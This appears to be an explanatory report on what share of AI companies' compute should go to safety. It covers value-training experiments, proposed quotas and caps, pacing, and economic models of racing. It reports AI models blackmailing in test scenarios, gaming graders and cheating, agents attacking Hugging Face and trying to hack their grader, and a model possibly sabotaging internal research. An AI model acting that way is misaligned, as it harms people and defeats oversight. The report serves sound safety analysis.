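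This training took very little compute. One pass over 3 million tokens takes about 0.00005% as much as pretraining the same model on 6 trillion tokens. Generating and revising the examples takes more, as does trying the many versions that researchers discard, but the scarce resource was probably the researchers' judgement about what to put in the examples.

A model can score low on these scenarios without having good values. Training on similar scenarios improved the scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader set of automated tests, where the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic used such scenarios in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A company that judged its value training by these scenarios could conclude much too early that it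 had done enough.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. In one experiment, a large, well-constructed set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although it didn't target blackmail. Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same information rewritten as chat. The researchers suspect that models are used to learning facts from documents, and that chat training may partly teach models to invent answers about themselves.

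These gains lasted through later RL, but that RL used environments designed to make the model harmless. It was itself value training, so the result isn't direct evidence that capability training leaves trained values intact. Better evidence is that Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, all of which also went through capability training. Opus 4.5 took no harmful actions in the original scenarios. But Anthropic made many other changes to those models, so the improvement can't be credited to these methods alone. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

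### Adding good conduct to RL

OpenAI researchers wrote realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education, and used RL to reward a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared it with a model trained with the same amount of RL compute but without this data. The model rewarded for good conduct did better on more than 80% of over 50 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, including tests in fields its training had not covered. The improvement also persisted when users tried to make the model behave badly.

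PaperAgent's *What Drives AI Model Evolution?* reports that the "beneficial trait" data made up only 5% of the RL mix. That account warrants some caution, because it also misreports the share of tests that improved as an "80% improvement". The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* likewise describes the amount as small.

Five percent of RL could still be a lot of compute. If a model's RL uses as much compute as its pretraining, and each example takes the same amount, then 5% of the RL data uses 5% as much compute as pretraining. As a share of pretraining compute, that is about 100,000 times as much as a pass over Anthropic's advice dataset, yet people describe both as small amounts of value training. The experiments used different models and tests, so they cannot show which method achieves more per unit of compute.

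An independent replication, *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), had mixed results. OpenAI has not published its data, so the researchers wrote their own and trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on it. With 100 RL steps of 512 attempts each, they reproduced the main findings, including better conduct in new fields and more resistance to pressure. The effect was much weaker on two other models. The researchers suspect that their data was not good enough to improve those models and that newer models have less room for improvement. If they are right, adding more of the same data would achieve little.

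### Does value training have to keep pace?

There is a reasonable case that value training has to grow along with capability training. The late o3 checkpoint followed its grader much more closely than the early one, so longer capability RL may require more value training to counter the effect. Kutasov and colleagues warn that companies are quickly expanding and changing their capability environments, and that standard value datasets may carry over to new situations less well than before. For example, chat training that had worked for earlier models was inadequate for Claude 4 once it used tools.

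Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives another argument for growth. Its author thinks models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough for the more serious work people now give them. An error rate that is acceptable in a chatbot could be disastrous in an agent that runs a company's computers. The author doubts that one clever idea will close the gap, and wants methods that turn more compute into better behavior.

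Anthropic's results suggest that more data can help once the data is good. Expanding the set of scenarios with reasons from about 30 million tokens to 85 million cut the rate of harmful actions from about 3% to 1%, roughly in proportion. If that pattern continued, reaching 0.1% would take around 800 million tokens. Two rounded results are far too few to establish the pattern, and differences of a percentage point were within the margin of error in a related experiment. Even so, 800 million tokens is only about 0.013% of 6 trillion.

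In the same study, the quality and placement of data mattered more than quantity. Adding reasons improved the results about fivefold with no increase in data, and switching to advice then allowed a 28-fold reduction in data. Timing may also matter, since Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from examples added late in base-model training. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments in which documents that discussed cheating by Claude, without demonstrating it, could make a model cheat more or less, depending on their content.

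On balance, the evidence favours broadening value training as models take on new kinds of work, but gives little reason to increase its compute as fast as capability compute. Claude 4 needed training that carried over to tool use, and a small dataset was enough for the scenarios Anthropic tested. In a separate experiment, adding tool descriptions to existing safety environments made RL reduce harmful actions faster, even though the model never needed the tools. This kind of change takes almost no extra compute.

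Reward-seeking is the main reason to doubt that more value training will help. A model that has learned to predict what its grader wants can use that skill to score well in value training, just as it does in coding, so more graded examples of honesty may only teach it when honesty is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues point out that training on more situations may not remove reward-seeking if the model correctly predicts what each grader wants. Training on reasons before RL might work better, but nobody has shown that it prevents reward-seeking during a long capability training run.

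No published experiment appears to vary the ratio of value training to capability training at frontier scale. Højmark and colleagues varied the amount of capability RL in a model with no safety training. Kutasov and colleagues varied the value data on top of fixed capability training, and OpenAI compared one share of value data with none. A company could test how the two interact by training copies of the same base model with 0%, 1%, 5% and 20% of their RL compute on value tasks, then repeating all four runs with ten times as much RL. If the 1% copies behaved equally well in both sets of runs, a constant share would be enough. If the larger runs needed only the same absolute amount of value training as the smaller ones, the share could safely fall as RL grows. Eight large runs would be expensive, and smaller models might give the wrong answer if reward-seeking appears only after a lot of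 RL.

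## What share do people argue for, and why?

No published experiment shows how much safety work a frontier model needs. People who propose a share therefore argue from the size of the risks, comparisons with other industries, or how much compute a company could give up. Most of them want a share several times the 6% of R&D compute that Anthropic estimated for itself.

### Minimums for safety and caps on capability

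In the best-known request, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that AI might soon outperform people in many areas, that researchers had not solved the main technical problems of controlling such systems, and that only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

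The target is a share of the total budget, which includes salaries as well as chips, and "ethical use" covers much more than safety research. This makes the target easier to reach than it looks. If work that also improves capability counted, some companies might already meet it.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested that US regulators set two minimums, for example 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. The remaining 5% would have to cover capability research, idle chips and everything else. Outside auditors would enforce the minimums, and the government would adjust them as it measured how capable the models had become.

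Dean and Larsen would instead cap the compute used for capability R&D. Their main estimate uses a cap of 15% of all compute, and their worked example uses 20%. A company could divide the rest among customers, safety research and safeguards.

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) wants companies to commit to devoting 25% of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. ptd admits that the demand is weak, because the AI Futures Project's model predicts AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work at about 210. But ptd argues that companies might agree to it, and that a modest commitment would set a precedent for stronger ones.

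| Proposal | Number | Total | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues (2024) | at least 33% | AI R&D budget | safety and ethical use |
| AI Futures Project (August 2026) | at least 25% | all compute | published safety research |
| Dean and Larsen (November 2026) | at most 15% or 20% | all compute | capability R&D |
| ptd (November 2026) | 25%, then rising | compute | safety, from 205 on the index |

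Targets of 25% of all compute and a third of R&D compute are nearly the same if R&D takes 73% of a company's compute, since 25% of the total is then 34% of R&D compute. Raising Anthropic's safety compute from an estimated 4.4% of all its compute to 25% would multiply it by nearly six. At the spending reported for mid-2026, it would rise from about $20 million a week to about $115 million.

### Testing the nuclear comparison

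ptd took the 25% from nuclear power. Safety accounts for at least 20% to 30% of the capital cost of many plants, by ptd's reading of two industry documents, and 25% is the midpoint.

The threshold of 205 comes from a comparison of damage. ptd puts the cost of the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion and that of the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. Chernobyl was therefore about 117 to 233 times as costly, which is 6.9 to 7.9 doublings. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, because 5 points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models can complete. Starting from 169, an AI attack would match Chernobyl at

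169 + 5 × 6.9 ≈ 203 to 169 + 5 × 7.9 ≈ 208.

The doubling rate is the weakest part, as ptd acknowledges. If danger doubled every 10 points, the threshold would be 238 to 248, and if it doubled every 2.5 points, it would be 186 to 189. A model that can work twice as long without help isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. It might be no more dangerous until it can complete a whole attack, and then suddenly become much more dangerous.

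The 25% figure from nuclear power has a different problem, which is that it reflects the cost of meeting a safety standard, and AI developers have no comparable standard. Nuclear regulators require a plant to survive certain accidents, and the builder finds out what that costs. The regulators don't set a share of the budget for safety, so a reactor that could cool itself without pumps might meet the same requirement with a smaller share.

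Nuclear safety spending also covers parts of the finished plant, such as containment buildings, backup power and emergency cooling. The nearest equivalents in AI are value training and safeguards on a released model, but ptd proposes a share of compute, which would include research. Chernobyl's reactor had no full containment building like those on Western plants, so the 25% and $700 billion figures are for plants built to very different standards. If anything, that difference strengthens the case for spending on safety early. The comparison does support the modest conclusion that a mature industry can survive spending a quarter of its construction costs on safety.

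### What a 15% cap would do

Dean and Larsen's illustration shows where a cap would send a company's compute.

| Use of compute (invented company) | No cap | 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability work | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap frees 46 percentage points, of which 32 go to customers and only 7 to other R&D. A company could comply without giving safety research anything extra, so the proposal is mainly a way to slow capability research, with more safety work as a likely but optional benefit.

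Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build more capable successors at a rapidly increasing rate, by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting capability work from 66% of compute to 15% divides it by 4.4. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, 15% of the total will take about 13 months to reach the amount that 66% provided before the cut. The company's capability compute would then stay about 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap.

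The calculation leaves out a lot. Researchers would still have new ideas, and they would use the remaining compute for their best experiments, so progress should slow by less than compute is cut. Slower progress would also delay the AI systems that speed up research, which would lengthen the delay. Even so, the calculation explains why a large cut delays progress by only about a year, because capability compute capped at a percentage can keep growing with the company. Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use it to set up something more lasting.

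### Should the share rise with capability?

One argument for a rising share is that failures will do more damage. Boaz Barak, who wrote the March 2026 post with four fake graphs, thinks alignment is improving, but more slowly than the stakes are rising. If the same failure would do twice as much damage, its probability has to halve to keep the expected harm the same.

That does not settle what should happen to the share, because total compute is growing too. Let D be the factor by which potential damage grows and G the factor by which a company's compute grows. If the chance of failure falls in proportion to safety effort raised to a power k, then the safety share has to be multiplied by

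D^(1/k) ÷ G.

On ptd's assumption, going from 169 to 205 makes D about 147. If this takes two years and compute grows sixteenfold, the share has to grow about ninefold, from 4.4% to 40%, when k is 1 (doubling the effort halves the risk). When k is 2 (doubling the effort cuts the risk to a quarter), the share can fall to 3.3%. Nobody knows k for AI safety. People who think alignment is mainly careful engineering are in effect assuming that k is high, and those who expect it to need a scientific breakthrough are assuming that k is low for the present kind of effort.

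A more concrete reason to expect safety compute to rise is that models are becoming harder to check. To be 95% confident that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one task in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 test runs without a failure. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs. If the agent's tasks also become ten times longer, testing takes 1,000 times as much compute. Better tests could reduce this, for example by focusing on the situations most likely to cause failures, but a run without a failure is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests.

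Monitoring has already increased the compute used for safety. OpenAI took on its 20% overhead in response to its models' new capabilities, not to meet a target for safety's share of compute.

The third reason is that AI can now do research. When people do all the safety work, a company that doubles its safety compute may have too few researchers to use it. If AI agents can design and run the experiments, more compute leads almost directly to more research. This was the idea behind OpenAI's Superalignment team, which seemed speculative in 2023. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's R&D tasks.

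However, people still have to check the results. If 20 researchers can each check five AI-run projects a week, compute for 1,000 projects a week would leave 900 unchecked. Having other AI systems check them would remove this limit only if those systems were trustworthy, which the research is partly meant to establish. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous" and doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. It seems reasonable to expect the useful amount of safety compute to rise as AI systems get better at research, but not without limit.

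A rule that raises the share at a threshold can also give companies a reason to score just below it. Under ptd's proposal, a company at 204 on the index has no extra obligation, while a company at 205 must set aside 25% of its compute. A gradual increase would avoid this. For instance, going from 5% at 175 to 25% at 205 would add two-thirds of a percentage point for each point on the index. The AI Futures Project would also include private benchmarks in the government's measurements to make them harder to game.

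### Objections to a fixed ratio

Much of the best safety work needs very little compute. The advice dataset that nearly eliminated harmful actions in Anthropic's tests, for example, would account for a negligible share of any company's total. A company required to use 25% of its compute for safety might run huge, pointless experiments to meet the quota. Supporters of a quota can reply that the successful dataset came only after a long search, and that OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly lacked the compute to try some of its ideas. The reply is fair, but it supports giving safety researchers the compute they ask for rather than an amount set in advance. Bengio and colleagues' version avoids some of the problem because it sets a share of the budget, which a company can spend on people.

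A quota also gives developers a reason to relabel capability work so that it counts toward the quota. Westover and Sheffield would address this by classing doubtful work as capability, and the AI Futures Project would require publication. A high quota is in one respect easier to check than a low one, because an audit too imprecise to tell 4% from 8% could still tell 4% from 25%. But developers would have a much stronger incentive to cheat at 25%, so it isn't obvious which quota would be more reliable in practice.

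Better methods, such as more efficient monitors, can reduce the share devoted to safety without making anyone less safe, but the reduction would count as backsliding under a fixed quota. One reply is that the company should put the savings toward the many safety problems it hasn't solved. This makes sense for research, where the need is open-ended, but less sense for safeguards, which have a defined job. A sensible quota would therefore cover only research, and safeguards would have to meet a performance standard instead.

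The AI Futures Project thinks that regulators should ideally limit risk itself. In its example, a company would have to keep existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, below 1% a month. The company could choose how to meet the limit, including by using safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. Compute is a poor measure of safety, but an auditor can count it, whereas nobody can yet measure existential risk well enough to tell 1% from 3%. The project accepts that risk assessments would be subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse them.

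The argument for committing to a share early is that companies may be less willing to do so later. In Gan's economic model, promising a constant share before knowing which safety methods will work has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability. This exception is important because much safety work does advance capability.

### Pace instead of share

A larger share for safety research does not give researchers more time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes "safety progress", the ability to develop more capable AI safely, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold back development when safety requires it. A quota for safety research increases only safety progress, while a cap or a delay provides restraint. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

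Suppose a company uses 100 units of R&D compute a year, 6 of them for safety, and is a year away from building a dangerous model. It will have used 6 units for safety by then. Either doubling the safety share or taking two years instead of one would raise that to 12. Taking two years would also give its researchers twice as long to learn from one experiment before starting the next, and give outside evaluators and governments twice as much time.

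Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to hold a version of this view in 2026. In August, according to Constantin, Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI stopped some of its training. A month later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that prevention could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

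Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He thinks extra time is useful now because current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. He believes one or two more years of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on development speed, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states.

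In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed five elements for a US law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. None of the five is a minimum share for safety. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its future ones. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

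In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. If careful engineering is enough, a year or two of extra work might well be decisive. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, and would rather pause AI R&D as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. The two sides disagree more about how hard alignment is than about whether to slow down.

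*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that no one knows what pacing means or how to carry it out, so opponents can attack plans that nobody has made and supporters can promise benefits that no mechanism would deliver. Amodei uses the term to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard each model, while the AI Futures Project uses it to mean delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability.

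Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stop its capability research alone, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if no one follows. Irving was replying to Scott Alexander, who had argued against unilateral pauses. The company could define the pause in terms of its existing teams, which avoids much of the trouble of writing a definition that fits every company. Safety's share of its R&D would also rise sharply without a quota, because most of the other research would have stopped.

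### Waiting periods or compute caps?

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much delay several measures would produce.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other R&D continues | 2 to 3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI R&D | about 2 weeks to full automation of AI R&D, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
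| Waiting 60 to 90 days | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |
| Capping capability R&D at 15% of compute | about a year to an intelligence explosion |

The estimates for the three delays are medians from a model with wide ranges of uncertainty, and the project that produced them favours caps. They also rely on generous assumptions about the waiting periods. Lifland assumed that a 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. But Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could introduce improvements in small steps and wait much less. Anthropic has promised to try the 14-day wait as an experiment, which Lifland considers useful practice.

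Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would rather restrict how companies use models internally than cap compute, mainly as part of a system in which companies assess each model's risk. Focusing on internal use makes sense because a new model working on its company's own code could sabotage research or influence the values of its successor. A 15% cap would not stop a company from giving that work to its newest, least understood model.

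Replying to Hubinger in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (writing as elifland and romeo, 2026) judge caps "similarly good or slightly better" compared with deployment lags, which require models to be, say, nine months old before they can do AI R&D. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has longer-term and structural advantages. They would ideally combine the two, but think the choice is close enough that people should push for whichever is more feasible. Lifland points out that a lag would need the same compute accounting as a cap.

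How much each measure slows progress depends on what is driving it. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's R&D. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the true figure is under half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

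software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45,

where labour includes work by both people and AI. If a cap cuts capability compute from 66% to 15% of the total and labour stays the same, progress falls to 51% of its former speed. If a waiting period instead forces researchers to use older models that halve the effective labour, progress falls to 68%. These inputs are only illustrations, and a nine-month lag might reduce labour by far more than half. A cap would also restrict AI labour, which runs on the same chips, so 51% is probably too high. Tadepalli's result favours limits on compute, but it doesn't address Hubinger's concern about what a new model might do inside the company.

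### Competition and momentum

Many people reject both quotas and slowdowns because taking compute away from capability research could let China catch up. Amodei partly shares this concern and gives it as a reason not to pause. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, answers that the United States leads China by only a few months in research but has about nine times as much AI compute, and that the compute lead is the one that matters.

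In Parrack's numbers, the United States has 9 times as much compute as China. If China put half of its compute into AI R&D, the United States could still put in 2.7 times as much under a 15% cap (15% of 9 is 1.35, against 0.5 for China). Parrack also estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If the Chinese company put half of its compute into capability research, the two companies would be about even under the cap (15% of 3.5 is 0.525, against 0.5).

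The result changes if China pools its compute and the American companies do not, an objection Parrack lists. If five American companies shared the 9 units equally, each would have 0.27 units for capability research under the cap, about half of what a single Chinese national project could use. A 15% cap is therefore acceptable against separate Chinese companies but riskier against a united effort. It would be riskier still if export controls failed and the nine-to-one ratio shrank. Mowshowitz says Amodei's answer includes support for three bills that would help restrain China, and he agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

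Parrack adds that companies might lose less by slowing down than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. And if China can steal a model's weights, or train its own models on the output of American ones, a research lead of a few months is worth little until companies improve their security. A slower pace would give them time to improve it.

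Another objection concerns investment. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives most of the current progress, and that a pause would frighten investors away and might permanently end the attempt to build superintelligence. wolajacy considers that outcome worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This argument is stronger against a complete halt than against a cap. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a capped company has more than twice as much compute for paying customers, so its revenue could keep growing while its research slowed. But investors who had paid for rapid progress toward superintelligence might still leave.

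## What do economic models say about the right share?

A company that weighs only its own costs and benefits will usually choose less safety than society would want. Suppose another $1 billion of safety work would lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the company's owners would bear $500 billion of the loss. The work is worth $10 billion to society but only $0.5 billion to the owners, so they would turn it down.

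Competition adds to the problem, because compute used for safety doesn't improve the next model, and a rival may release a better one first. Companies have more reason to prevent failures that mainly hurt their own customers, such as an agent that deletes a client's files. Economists have therefore focused on catastrophes, which mostly harm people who have no dealings with the company.

### Racing against rivals

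*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity, e, is how much each team minds losing. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

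If n teams compete without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, each of them chooses

s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning, but the extra danger matters to it only in cases where it would have won anyway, and those are rarer when it has more rivals. If enmity is halved, the chance of disaster falls to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

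More information can also make the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn either their own capabilities or everyone's. This is a reason against public reports on compute, which would tell companies something about their rivals' progress. But a large part of the case for such reports is that they would help companies make agreements and check them, which the teams in this model can't do. The safety level s is not a share of compute, so the model can't be used to calculate the right share.

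Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied competitors that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. They found that among identical competitors, more expensive compute leads to more safety only if performance scales faster than safety. This is probably because competitors then buy less compute, which reduces performance more than it reduces safety. The condition may well hold for value training, since Anthropic got good results from a very small dataset. It is less likely to hold for monitoring, which needs more compute as agents do more work.

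They also found that a large enough subsidy to one competitor could make the probability of disaster as low as desired. Subsidising a competitor usually helps if it believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, but often makes things worse if it is only somewhat more cautious. A company that asks for public support on the grounds that it is more careful than its rivals would therefore have to show that the difference is large.

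*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

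Suppose, as an invented example, that the winner gains 100 if all goes well, every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. Winning is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20 on average, while losing to a rival is worth −0.3 × 300 = −90. It is therefore rational for each firm to try to win, even though all of them would be better off if nobody built the technology. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, this could explain why executives who invest billions in AI also call for rules that bind the whole industry.

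Limiting compute doesn't always reduce the risk of catastrophe in this model. When there are few firms, giving each more resources can lower the risk because they use some of the extra for safety, but when there are many firms, more resources raise it.

Competition can also slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait so that rivals take the risk of trying it out. The incentive to wait seems weaker at the frontier in 2026, where companies release new models every few months.

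### What should a society spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculated what a whole society should be willing to pay to reduce that risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person of about $85,000. How much a society should spend depends on how much the spending lowers the risk.

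If s is the share of income that a society spends on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of η = 0.01, δ = 1% and V = 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the society should spend just under 2% of its income.

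In Jones's fuller baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is half as large, the best share is 8.3%. These figures are based only on the value of people already alive, and placing even a modest value on future generations roughly doubles the baseline share.

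Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. It was zero in a third, where the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. The effectiveness of spending is the weakest input, since nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the risk of extinction.

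Jones's result can't be turned into a share of one company's compute. It covers anything that reduces the risk, which could include defences against engineered viruses and government oversight as well as research at AI companies. The amounts are also too large: even 1% of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, while all of Anthropic's compute cost about $24 billion a year at the mid-2026 rate estimated earlier, including roughly $1 billion for safety research. The result does suggest that the value of avoiding a catastrophe is unlikely to limit safety spending, and a shortage of useful projects is a better reason to spend less.

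### Dividing one company's compute

Gan modelled the split inside a company directly. The model follows one developer through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The company divides its compute among capability research x, safety research s and customers i, so

x + s + i = 1.

Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at a pace of

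φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. The factor φ(F) grows tenfold over the period, because better models speed up research. The exponent ε describes how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it at ½, so a company needs four times the research compute to double its pace.

The starting split gives 50% of compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. With this split, the takeoff takes 18 months. Safety gets 9% of research compute, more than the 6% Anthropic estimated for itself.

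Suppose a regulator wants to move 10 more percentage points of compute to safety. Taking them from capability research cuts its share from 50% to 40% and slows the pace of progress by about 11% (a factor of √0.8). The takeoff then ends about 1.3 months later, which is less than an 11% delay because the company's compute keeps growing. If the 10 points come from customers instead, customers lose 22% of their compute, but the takeoff isn't delayed.

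Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S that reduces all later danger. The chance of losing control of AI in a given month is roughly

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S).

The first term, h, is the danger from simply having a model of a given capability, so it adds up month by month. The second is the danger from training a stronger model whose properties are not yet known. At the starting split, a year of safety research reduces all later danger by about 64%. Tripling safety's share of compute from 5% to 15% makes knowledge grow only 37% faster, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the share.

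Gan took the level of danger from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which an 18-month takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe. The table shows what happens if a constant increase in safety compute comes out of the compute used to serve customers, while capability research keeps its 50% share. Gan measures customers' loss with an index of the services they receive during the takeoff. The index values each extra unit of compute less than the one before.

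| Services customers give up | Safety's share of all compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 58% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 41% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 31% |

Gan's main results use the 11.5% budget, which is a policy setting rather than an optimum. The model can therefore show what a given sacrifice would achieve, but not how large the sacrifice should be.

Jones's value of life gives a rough idea of whether 11.5% is too high or too low. Suppose the starting risk were only 1%, and Gan's best use of that budget, described below, cut it by about half. At $10 million a life, this would be worth about $50,000 to each American, or $17 trillion for the whole country. If safety research were a hundred times less effective than Gan assumes, the benefit would still be around $170 billion, about seven times Anthropic's annual compute spending. One company can't halve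 the world's risk alone, but the calculation suggests that 11.5% is probably too small if the danger is close to what Gan assumes.

### Who should give up the compute?

Customers lose something whether the extra compute for safety comes from their share or from capability research. Taking it from their share reduces the service they get during the takeoff. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the end of the takeoff, when the company no longer needs capability research and can use those chips for something else.

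How much this delay matters depends on how many of the freed chips customers can use. If they can use them all, finishing a month later deprives them of a large improvement in service. If the chips are badly suited to serving customers, or demand is too low, they lose little. At a break-even point between these cases, taking compute from customer service or from capability research reduces the danger equally for the same loss of service. If customers can use more of the chips than that, the compute for extra safety should come from customer service, and if they can use fewer, some should come from capability research too.

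In Gan's baseline, taking compute for safety from research is as good as taking it from customers if customers can use 63.5% of the company's compute after the takeoff. This calculation starts from the second row of the table, where safety gets 14.8% of compute. Taking one more percentage point from research reduces danger 25% more than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives safety research more time. If customers could use 95% of compute after the takeoff, they would also lose 68% more in services when the point came from research, so it would be better to take it from customers. If they could use only 45%, they would lose 6% less, so the point should come from research.

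The answer also depends on how much compute already goes to research. If that share starts above 64%, research should be worthwhile even if customers could use every freed chip. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. That favors research by this test, but some of that spending is not research, so the research share could be below 64%.

At the 11.5% budget, the source of the compute barely affects the risk. With the best timing, the chance of catastrophe is 51.0% if all the compute is taken from serving customers, and 50.1% if some also comes from capability research, in the case that most favours using research compute. At a 69.1% budget, those figures are 30.0% and 14.5%. A regulator could take the compute for a modest increase from whichever source makes the rule easier to enforce, but should expect a very large increase to slow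 capability research.

### Spending early

The timing of safety research matters much more at the 11.5% budget. If customers fund a constant share, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If safety instead gets 25.8% of compute for about the first 12 months and 5% for the last six, the chance falls to 52%. The best schedule Gan found has twelve stages and lowers the chance to 51%. In that schedule, safety's share of compute starts above a third and falls to 5% by about month 15.

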